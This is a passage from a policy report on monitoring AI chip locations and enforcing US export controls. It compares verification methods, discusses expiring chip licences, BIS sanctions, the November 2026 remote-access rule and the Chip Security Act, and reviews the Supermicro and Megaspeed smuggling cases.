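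TechCrunch's point about smuggled stock applies no matter who receives the data. To identify a chip as smuggled, someone has to compare its location with a record of where it is allowed to be, and the documented readings don't include that record. The buyer of a smuggled server also has no reason to install the agent or keep it running.

BIS depends on what customers hand over. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify their products' identity and location for BIS audits, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reported that the records are used in those audits. This is useful when a company cooperates, but the software runs on the company's own computer, so when a company does not cooperate, BIS would also want other evidence.

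### Other ways to find a chip

The table compares timed checks with the alternatives. The accuracy figures for timing and satellites come from IAPS, and the comments on cost are based mainly on Avellar.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost to whoever checks | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | Low per chip once landmarks exist | Keep the chip powered, connected and reachable |
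| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 m with a clear signal | Low per reading, plus antennas at each site | Install an antenna and leave the signal alone |
| Tracker in the shipment | Similar to satellite or phone positioning | One device per crate, plus someone to follow it | Nothing, until someone unpacks the crate |
| Company records and certificates | Only as good as the documents | Low | Supply honest paperwork |
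| Live video inspection | One room at one moment | Moderate | Point the camera where the inspector asks |
| Physical inspection | Exact, for the chips examined | High | Open the doors and racks |
| Request to return a chip | Shows that the chip was within a day or two's shipping | Moderate | Remove the chip and send it in |

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing but works poorly for data centres. Its signals often cannot get through the walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and civilian GPS is easy to imitate. IAPS mentions one demonstration that cost about $200 and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests timing signals over satellite links, which might be more secure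 than the internet but would probably still require antennas at the owner's site. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes using authenticated satellite signals only for buildings near a border.

Internet addresses are a cheaper clue to a chip's location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring pages that their operators had left public, at addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's caution that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere. But the pages also gave each chip's unique identifier, so an agency with a registry could have looked up who bought the chips without the holders' consent.

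Trackers in shipments fill the main gap in timed checks, which cannot locate a chip until it is powered up in a data centre. A battery-powered tracker can report from a crate in a warehouse, and a hidden one needs no cooperation. But if someone moves the servers into other boxes, the tracker stays with the original packaging and no longer shows where the servers are.

Certifications and other documents cost little and scale well. Avellar suggests tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse records. Because companies can forge these documents, Avellar expects the method to work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication.

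Physical inspection is the most convincing method, but Avellar reserves it for high-risk exports because of its cost. Inspectors can also be deceived. US prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial numbers. An inspector who only checks labels can miss this, so Avellar recommends checking that the equipment runs. In a stronger version, the inspector would also obtain a signed reply from a powered-on chip during the visit, combining attestation with visual inspection.

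The most unusual method Avellar compares is the random return request. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a company had diverted 10% of its chips, 20 random requests would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time. If it had diverted 1%, the chance would be 18%, so the method is better at detecting large diversions than small ones. Avellar thinks the burden is tolerable because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

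Timed checks are still cheap by comparison, although estimates vary. Avellar, citing the IAPS study, gives less than $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The study's own summary gives a lower figure of under $1 million for the whole system for several years. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 chips at $31,000 each, the price implied by the largest smuggling allegation. Investigating failed checks could easily cost more than the checks themselves.

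### From a failed check to an investigation

The usual advice after a slow or missing reply is to repeat the check first. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes flagging a chip only if its replies are consistently slow or missing over hours or days. If a chip in its reported location failed one check in 20 purely by chance, it would fail four in a row only once in 160,000 attempts.

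Repeating the check deals with congestion, but most failures don't happen purely by chance. A firewall blocks every message until somebody reconfigures it, and a roundabout route stays roundabout until a network provider changes it. For failures that persist, the outline suggests tracing the messages' path, comparing the result with databases of internet addresses, and asking the internet provider. Officials would open a formal investigation only after these steps. Avellar's sequence continues from there, with a video or on-site inspection if the readings still look wrong.

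This gives an agency a practical reason to set its rules in advance. If 1% of 100,000 chips were silent on a given day, the agency would have to explain 1,000 chips, or 125 servers at eight chips each. Staff could phone the owners of all 125 servers but could not visit them all, and by the next day some of the silent servers would be different. A rule requiring a visit only after, say, 30 days of unexplained silence would give most of the innocent cases time to resolve themselves.

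### Chips that stop working without permission

The alternative to sending people is to build the consequence into the chip. IAPS refers readers to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, for the idea of "operating licenses", which resemble a software subscription. The chip holds a digital licence that expires after a set time or amount of computing, and it needs a newly signed one to keep running. If the issuer renews licences only after a successful location check, a chip that fails the check or stops responding loses permission to run when its current licence expires.

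A chip's designer can choose what happens when a location check fails. IAPS describes "region locking", which disables a chip completely when nobody can verify its location, and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in one part of the world. A milder response would slow the chip's data exchange with other chips until the owner resolves the problem. This would affect a large cluster training an AI model, which depends on fast connections, much more than someone using a single chip. A designer could also prevent the chip from starting after a failed renewal but let it finish whatever it is already running. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* uses the term geofencing for limiting a chip's behaviour inside or outside a set of boundaries.

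Mobile phones already work a little like this. Networks compare a phone's identification number with a list of stolen handsets and refuse to connect those on it. Disconnecting an AI chip would be less effective, because it can do valuable work in a sealed building with no outside connection, whereas a phone is of little use without a network. A chip's licence therefore has to expire by itself, without needing a command from outside.

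Licences of this kind would change the incentives more than any other method considered here, because a chip that stopped checking in would stop working when its licence expired, without an official having to act. In the deterrence formula, they mainly reduce the smuggler's gain. Suppose a licence lasts 90 days and a server has a useful life of three years. A diverted server would then run for at most 90 days, about 8% of its life, and a buyer who knew this might pay around $20,000 for a machine that normally costs $250,000. This would hold even if the shell company that sold it had no assets and the dealer lived beyond the reach of any US court. The example also suggests that licences need not be very short, which matters to lawful users.

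All of this works only if the lock can't be bypassed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, in which a tamper-resistant secure processor applies agreed rules to the AI chip. Once such a processor existed, adding location checks to it would probably take less than a year. A strong enough version, which is still some way from current products, would make location checks unnecessary, because a government that could trust a chip to follow the rules anywhere would care less where it was.

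### Objections to remote disabling

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The company argued that any such feature would give hackers a way in and create further vulnerabilities.

This security argument is strongest against a secret switch that can stop a chip on command. An expiring licence that every buyer knows about is different, because nobody can use it to halt a particular chip immediately. But a thief who stole the key that signs renewals could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely, and an attacker who took the renewal service offline for long enough could stop lawful chips around the world. Hospitals and banks that rent computing power would be right to ask who guards that service. Nvidia also has a commercial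 interest in the question, since foreign customers may prefer chips whose licences no American agency can let lapse, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong.

Events in China in 2025 showed how damaging even the suspicion of a back door could be. Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia over alleged back doors, and Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* notes that the company has denied their allegations of back doors, kill switches and spyware. A real disabling feature, even one that activated only after diversion, would make such denials much harder to believe and might help Chinese chip makers win customers in third countries. A read-only monitor like Fleet Intelligence avoids most of this, but it cannot do anything to a smuggled chip.

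Locking chips that fail a timed location check could also harm lawful users. If more than half of nearby chips can fail the strictest test, a lock tied to that test would shut down a large part of the legal market in its first week. Better calibration would help, but small error rates still add up. If renewal wrongly failed for one chip in 10,000 each month, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose one a month on average. Training runs often keep thousands of chips working in step, so losing one can interrupt the whole job. Grace periods and a person to call would prevent most of the damage, but smugglers would get the same extra weeks.

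The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls slowing down chips a powerful incentive to comply, but would allow it only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security. It also says future chips may need tamper-resistant hardware. This caution seems about right. A monitoring system can be wrong quite often if a failed check only leads to a phone call, but a system that switches off hardware needs to be far more reliable than anything in the published tests.

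### Chips already sold

None of these locks exists on chips already in use, and adding one later is difficult. A timed check is the easiest to add. Avellar thinks a firmware update, which changes the software built into the chip, could add it within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates the approach as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years. The owner has to install the update. A lawful cloud company might do so to keep its supplier happy, but the holders of the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI believes are in China will not.

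Adding a lock to existing chips is even less promising, because the owner may be able to remove it by restoring the old firmware. The H100 seems to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed. Adding an expiry date to a chip that was sold to work indefinitely would also be hard to defend, legally and otherwise.

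For older chips, governments and suppliers can only use methods that don't depend on the chip itself, such as tracing paperwork, visiting sites and asking for random returns. A registry of past sales would make these methods more useful. Suppliers could also limit repairs and software support to owners who pass a location check, which would put some pressure on companies that still want to do business with the supplier.

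A rule for new chips would therefore take years to cover most of the world's computing power. In the meantime, it could make unlocked chips more valuable. If new servers stopped working three months after diversion, smugglers would have a strong reason to look for second-hand H100s, for which Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation.

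## The legal powers and sanctions behind chip monitoring

A failed location check can lead to a penalty only if a law forbids what happened and gives an agency the power to act on it. For American AI chips, that law is mainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which BIS issues licences and punishes violations. The export regulations apply to the chip as well as to the seller. The National Law Review (2026) explained that a controlled chip from a foreign factory remains subject to them even after someone builds it into a foreign-made server. A neocloud in Kuala Lumpur can therefore break American law without dealing with an American company, though penalising it is much harder.

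### What the United States can do to a violator

ECRA provides for prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, a public list of parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and federal agents can seize the goods.

| Sanction | Maximum | What the authorities must show | Effect on a foreign company with no US assets |
|---|---|---|---|
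| Criminal conviction | $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Little, unless police arrest someone abroad or at a US airport |
| Civil fine | Twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $300,000 in the Act and was $374,474 after the 2025 inflation adjustment | A violation, on the balance of probabilities, usually without proof of intent | BIS can impose the fine but probably can't collect it |
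| Denial of export privileges | A ban on dealing in anything under the export regulations, often for years | A violation or a related conviction, or an imminent violation for a temporary order | Severe if the company still needs American technology |
| Entity List | A licence requirement with no end date, usually with a presumption of refusal | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests | Severe, until the owners start another company |
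| Seizure and forfeiture | The goods | Probable cause to seize, and more in court to keep them | None, unless the goods pass somewhere that US or cooperating officials can take them |

Criminal cases are the hardest to prove because prosecutors must show wilfulness, which means roughly that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A timed check might show that server 212 has left Kuala Lumpur, but not what the neocloud's director knew when he signed for it. His false receipt would be much better evidence of that. A company that was merely careless will usually escape prosecution, although a court can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. Prosecutors also need the defendant in person, and extradition treaties generally cover only conduct that both countries treat as a crime.

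Civil cases are easier for BIS because it doesn't normally have to prove intent. The maximum fine also grows with the size of the shipment, which avoids the problem Heyes identified with flat fines. The smuggler in the earlier example makes $100,000 on a server worth $250,000. The largest civil fine is $500,000 a server, so if he cares only about money, he stops once the chance of paying it exceeds 20%. For a company with no assets in the United States, that chance may be close to zero, since foreign courts rarely collect another government's fines.

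Denial orders and the Entity List can reach a foreign company that has no American assets because they act on its suppliers. Anyone who sells a controlled chip to a company under a denial order commits a violation, and many of those sellers do have American assets. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without warning, for up to 180 days at first. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List without showing that the company broke any law. These are probably the sanctions that matter to a foreign cloud company that hopes to grow, though not to a shell company.

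A chip that stops responding can trigger these sanctions only if someone has a legal duty to keep it responding. BIS could create that duty for some chips today by making it a condition of their export licences, because breaching a licence condition is already a violation.

### The rule of November 2026

An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gave BIS many more licences to which it could attach such conditions. A rule of this kind binds immediately, while the agency is still collecting public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the text and directing its release. WilmerHale took this unusual credit as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

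Under the rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), and transfers within those countries need one too. For exempt recipients with an American headquarters or parent, suppliers must file monthly reports naming the parties and their parents, the product, the quantity and the destination, according to The National Law Review. These reports don't show where the chips are six months after shipment.

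The rule also adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. This section concerns who uses the chips and applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in certain countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The section also covers subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries, and access through an intermediary. The rule exempts data centres that provide the computing power only for systems that recommend products or content, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

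Section 744.24 still applies after delivery. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold two years after buying its chips, BIS regards the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale pointed out that the rule binds whoever holds the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, and that American operators are not exempt.

Much depends on what the supplier knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are, and BIS expects them to keep records of the data centre's own checks. Lawyers differ slightly on the effect of a refusal to answer. WilmerHale wrote that it gives the supplier presumptive knowledge of a violation,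 while Jones Day and The National Law Review call it a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before shipping. If the supplier ships anyway, WilmerHale's reading would let BIS build much of its case on the refusal alone.

Data centres already providing "significant" computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one after that date "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale observed that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that the licence would lift, or define "significant" for this purpose.

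The threat therefore seems to affect future deliveries more than existing service. A data centre planning to buy another 5,000 chips at $31,000 each has $155 million of purchases at stake. One that already owns all the chips it needs could keep operating for years and be affected only when it wanted replacements.

Applying for a licence may also be risky, because an operator that applies by February will reveal its past customers to BIS. BIS maintains that an older rule already required a licence for some exports of this kind, for instance where a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It has told companies that violated this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster called the agency's claims about such earlier arrangements "contestable", but operators worried about them may still prefer not to apply.

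### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS may not have the power to impose all of this. It used to advise that a company renting out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the export regulations did not cover the service. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access. WilmerHale inferred that BIS had thought it needed a new statute. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. It would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled equipment if the department judged that the use posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

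The government answers that the rule controls the chips, as export rules always have. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of existing controls. The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. A chip that begins training models for a Chinese company has arguably changed its end use, even if nobody physically handles it.

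This argument looks fairly strong for new shipments, because BIS has long refused licences based on what a buyer will do with the goods. It looks weaker for a data centre that rents a few hours on existing servers to a new client, because the hardware stays where it is and the same company still runs it. However, agencies often ask Congress for clearer powers than they need, so BIS's support for the bill doesn't settle the matter.

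A court might take years to decide. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies, so a data centre would probably have to argue that the rule goes beyond the statute altogether or violates the Constitution. Few suppliers will want to be the test case. Congress could also act before a court rules. Eastland reported that the AI Overwatch Act, another bill that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, includes provisions against Chinese AI companies using chips in overseas data centres.

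### The Chip Security Act, clause by clause

The November rule covers customers in detail but doesn't require anyone to check where a chip is after delivery. The Chip Security Act would require such checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June 2026, is a 24-page version of the Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the Act's sponsors, offered it as an amendment to the defence bill.

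The requirement covers chips and servers designed or marketed for AI data centres once they are exported or transferred abroad. Chips inside the United States are exempt. Chips already abroad are covered only when someone transfers them, so a server that stays with its present owner would need no check.

The Commerce Department may accept any of four kinds of verification:

1. Regular audits or stock counts at the approved site.
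2. Regular signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the department considers reliable. (The bill calls these attestations, but a company signs them, not a chip.)
3. Timed checks using a landmark server.
4. Any other method or combination that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

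The department can choose different methods for different regions and companies, so it could carry out the Act without any chip reporting its location if it decided that audits and signed statements were enough.

The deadlines run from enactment. If the president signed the Act in late December 2026, the department would have to send Congress a study of the options in July 2027 and proposed regulations in September. The final rule and the requirement would follow by the end of 2027. A review of stronger mechanisms would be due a year after that, and the department could then require them within the next two years. A chip subject to those stronger mechanisms might not ship until the end of 2030.

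The bill would allow BIS to verify the ownership and location of exported chips and to keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. BIS could demand information for that record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. This is the registry that Fleet Intelligence lacks, but the bill would not require BIS to build it.

Under the bill, a violation of the Act, or of any regulation or licence under it, "shall be deemed a violation" of ECRA, so all the fines and prison terms described above would apply. The department could waive any requirement after giving Congress 30 days' notice and an analysis, if it found that, among other things, the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The clause about kill switches doesn't forbid the department to require them, and another clause leaves its other enforcement powers unchanged.

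### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. A House draft, dated 15 July 2025, gave industry more time and more choice.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
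| Accepted methods | Any technical or physical mechanism that verifies location | Audits, company certificates, timed checks or others | The same, with more organisations able to certify |
| Duty to notify BIS | Compulsory for licence holders who obtain credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | Left to the department, and triggered when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
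| Stronger mechanisms later | The department must require those it finds appropriate | The same | The department may require them |
| Penalty clause | None | None | Violations count as violations of ECRA |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an intermediate version of the bill on 26 March 2026. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that exporters needed confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". That version kept the one-year deadline and required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, the bill required checks only to the extent that they matched the Commerce Department's own recommendations, so the department could keep the requirements small by recommending little.

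The lack of a penalty clause in the earlier versions may have mattered less than it seems, because BIS would probably have issued the new requirements under its existing export powers, which already carry penalties. But a defendant could have argued that those penalties didn't apply, and the June wording removes that doubt.

The change to the duty to notify BIS seems more important. Under the introduced bill, a licence holder had to report only on obtaining credible information that something was wrong. If server 212 stopped replying, its owner could say that it had no such information. The June text covers a mechanism that fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted, which would include one that stops replying. It allows a reasonable time for repairs before the report is due. This is a better definition of a reportable event for any monitoring system that depends on replies. Unfortunately,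 under the same clause the final rule "may include" the duty but no longer has to.

Penalties would probably remain rare. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The office expected that "very few additional people and entities" would face penalties, and that federal revenue would rise by less than $500,000 over a decade. One civil fine at the fixed maximum would account for most of that amount. The estimate suggests that the office didn't expect location checks to lead to many cases. The Act could still succeed, because effective deterrence would also produce few fines.

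Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal training, objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version called only for "periodic" inspections. If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment or bring missing servers back for the day. Rehman wanted random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The bill doesn't rule these out, so the Commerce Department could still require them in its regulations. Rehman also thought the deadlines were far too long and urged the department to treat them as maximums.

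### The industry's objection and the sponsors' reply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Lawmakers had said since introducing the bill that the technology existed.

In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said of chip tracking in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

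Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of a private conversation is modest evidence. Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is stronger evidence that at least some kind of tracking is possible. The association's objection about testing is still reasonable, because the published accuracy figures come from ordinary computers and a feasible system may not be accurate enough to support a fine. But the objection applies mainly to timed checks. The bill also accepts stock counts and signed certificates, which companies have used for centuries.

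The argument may soon matter less in Congress. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the defence bill already included the Act. Eastland reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed, had given it the day before, and that the chip bills had changed little in the negotiations. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so passage looks likely.

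### Rewards for informants

A warehouse clerk or an accountant can often identify the person who ordered the false labels, which even a perfect location check can't do. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would set up a BIS programme to reward people who report export violations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved the measure, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

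The best-known American programme for paying informants belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. It pays them between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. On that scale, a $5 million export fine would earn the informant between $500,000 and $1.5 million. That might well persuade someone who helped to relabel servers for an ordinary wage to report the scheme, and his employer would have to worry that anyone in the warehouse could do the same. In the deterrence formula, informants raise the chance of detection (p). They also raise the chance that detection leads to a sanction (q), because they can testify about what the defendants knew.

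In a smuggling case, an informant promised 30 per cent of the money collected would get nothing if the fined shell company never paid. Such rewards would therefore attract more tips about server makers and large distributors than about the small intermediaries who do much of the smuggling. A fixed payment from public funds would avoid this problem but attract more false tips. Foreign informants would also need protection from dismissal or worse, which American employment law can't easily provide in a place like Johor, Malaysia.

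### What officials need before they can act on a reading

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and server 212 fails its timed check for 30 days in a row in 2028, BIS will still need several powers before it can do much about the failure.

BIS needs to be able to inspect the site. The June text lets BIS verify a chip's location however it considers appropriate, but an American statute can't give American officials a right to enter a building in Malaysia. The practical solution is to get consent in advance through the licence, which could require the neocloud to admit inspectors within, say, 48 hours. Refusing would then breach the licence, regardless of what the inspectors might have found.

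Inspectors also need records, especially a list of which chips should be at a site and who bought them. Export regulations already require companies to keep many transaction records for five years. Some countries have privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders, and the June text calls for BIS to be flexible where these apply. Too much flexibility would let smugglers keep their records in those countries to avoid inspection.

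If the case goes to court, the reading has to work as evidence. American courts accept machine-made records when a qualified person certifies how the system produced them, but the defence can still attack their reliability. Its lawyers would ask how often the check fails for chips that haven't moved, and whether anyone could have copied the key. A "fail" on a dashboard would not be enough to answer them, so BIS would need the original timings, the state of each landmark that day and published error rates. BIS could rely on much less evidence when deciding whether to grant the next licence.

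A rule could give the owner of an unreachable chip a fixed time to explain why it is unreachable or produce it, and treat the chip as diverted if the owner does neither. Officials would then not have to prove where it went. Prosecutors couldn't rely on this presumption alone in a criminal trial, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that judges may not tell a jury to presume a defendant's intent. The rule fits better with licensing, where BIS already uses something similar. Under a policy of October 2022, if a foreign government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. A similar timetable for chips would penalize prolonged silence without anyone having to find the server.

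All of this is easier when the host state helps. When BIS reviews licences for the five countries in the November rule, it considers how well each one enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials, so companies may wait longer for chips if their government blocks inspections. Malaysia has also changed its own law. Since July 2025 it has required permits for exports of American AI chips, so a neocloud that ships server 212 to Shenzhen without one now breaks Malaysian law. Malaysian authorities can enter the data centre and question its director, and Malaysian courts have jurisdiction over the company's assets.

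## Smuggling cases and Nvidia's tracking programme

Three recent cases show how US export controls have worked when AI chips seemed to be heading for China. In each case the law already allowed long prison terms and large fines, but the chips went undetected, or a suspect company went unpunished, for months or years. The table shows where each case stood in early December 2026.

| | Supermicro servers | Megaspeed | Rack in Shanghai |
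|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Supermicro's own compliance staff | The Commerce Department | Journalists |
| Delay | Seven months from a company audit to the first arrests | Two to three years from the start of the investigation to the blacklisting | About a year from the shipment to the discovery |
| Admitted or confirmed | A contractor pleaded guilty to four counts | Nothing about diversion | Gigabyte shipped equipment with those serial numbers to a Malaysian customer |
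| Charged but not proved | A co-founder and a manager conspired to divert servers | No public charges | No public charges |
| Suspected | More people may have known | The company diverted chips to China, which it denies | Someone moved the rack to China illegally |
| Consequence so far | Arrests and lost jobs | Nvidia stopped sales, and BIS later added the company to the Entity List | Gigabyte threatened to stop shipments |

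### The Supermicro servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people with ties to Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use, then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

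Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $31,000 a chip, that would be about 16,000 chips. The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought, so the value of the diverted servers may be lower, though news reports often treat the whole amount as smuggled.

Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang then allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*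 reports prosecutors' claim that one auditor who should have been on site was enjoying himself elsewhere at the buyer's expense. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for inspection, some in a warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025.

Four months later, the Commerce Department sent an officer to check. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies for the visit, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. It is unclear whether the officer believed what he saw. The charges came three months after the visit. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the scheme started around October 2023, which would mean the charges came about 29 months after it began.

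Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. In August, after an independent review, it said that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

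If the allegations are true, the compliance staff were suspicious, but senior people who wanted the sales overrode them. A location check could have shown sooner that the servers were missing. The dummies didn't work, so they couldn't have sent signed replies, and a rule that treated 30 days of silence as a breach would have flagged the May deliveries by the middle of June. But someone would still have had to act on the flag. If it had gone to the same compliance team, Liaw and Chang might have got that hold lifted too, so it would have needed to go to somebody they couldn't overrule, such as BIS.

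### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case began when the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. The department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to the company, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list the following month.

Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped selling to the customer because of its own inspections. He said servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up, and "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Both accounts may be true. But Nvidia stopped selling only after investigators had asked for its records, so the case is weak evidence that a supplier will cut off a suspicious customer unprompted.

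Huang also testified that he learned of the Megaspeed investigation sometime in 2024 and first suspected chip diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Megaspeed therefore stayed off the no-sale list for at least five months after Nvidia's chief executive learned of the investigation.

The list may not have stopped the chips anyway. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. If those dates are right, some of the hardware arrived at least six months after Nvidia's decision. Those shipments may have filled old orders, or Nvidia's list may not have bound the companies that build servers around its chips.

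The government took longer to impose its own sanction. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) reports that BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported the listing for months, but that the decision was up to Commerce.

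A lack of proof doesn't explain the delay very well, because BIS justified the listing by a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim any diversion had occurred. Investigators sometimes delay a public sanction to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed's chief executive already knew about the investigation because agents had interviewed her.

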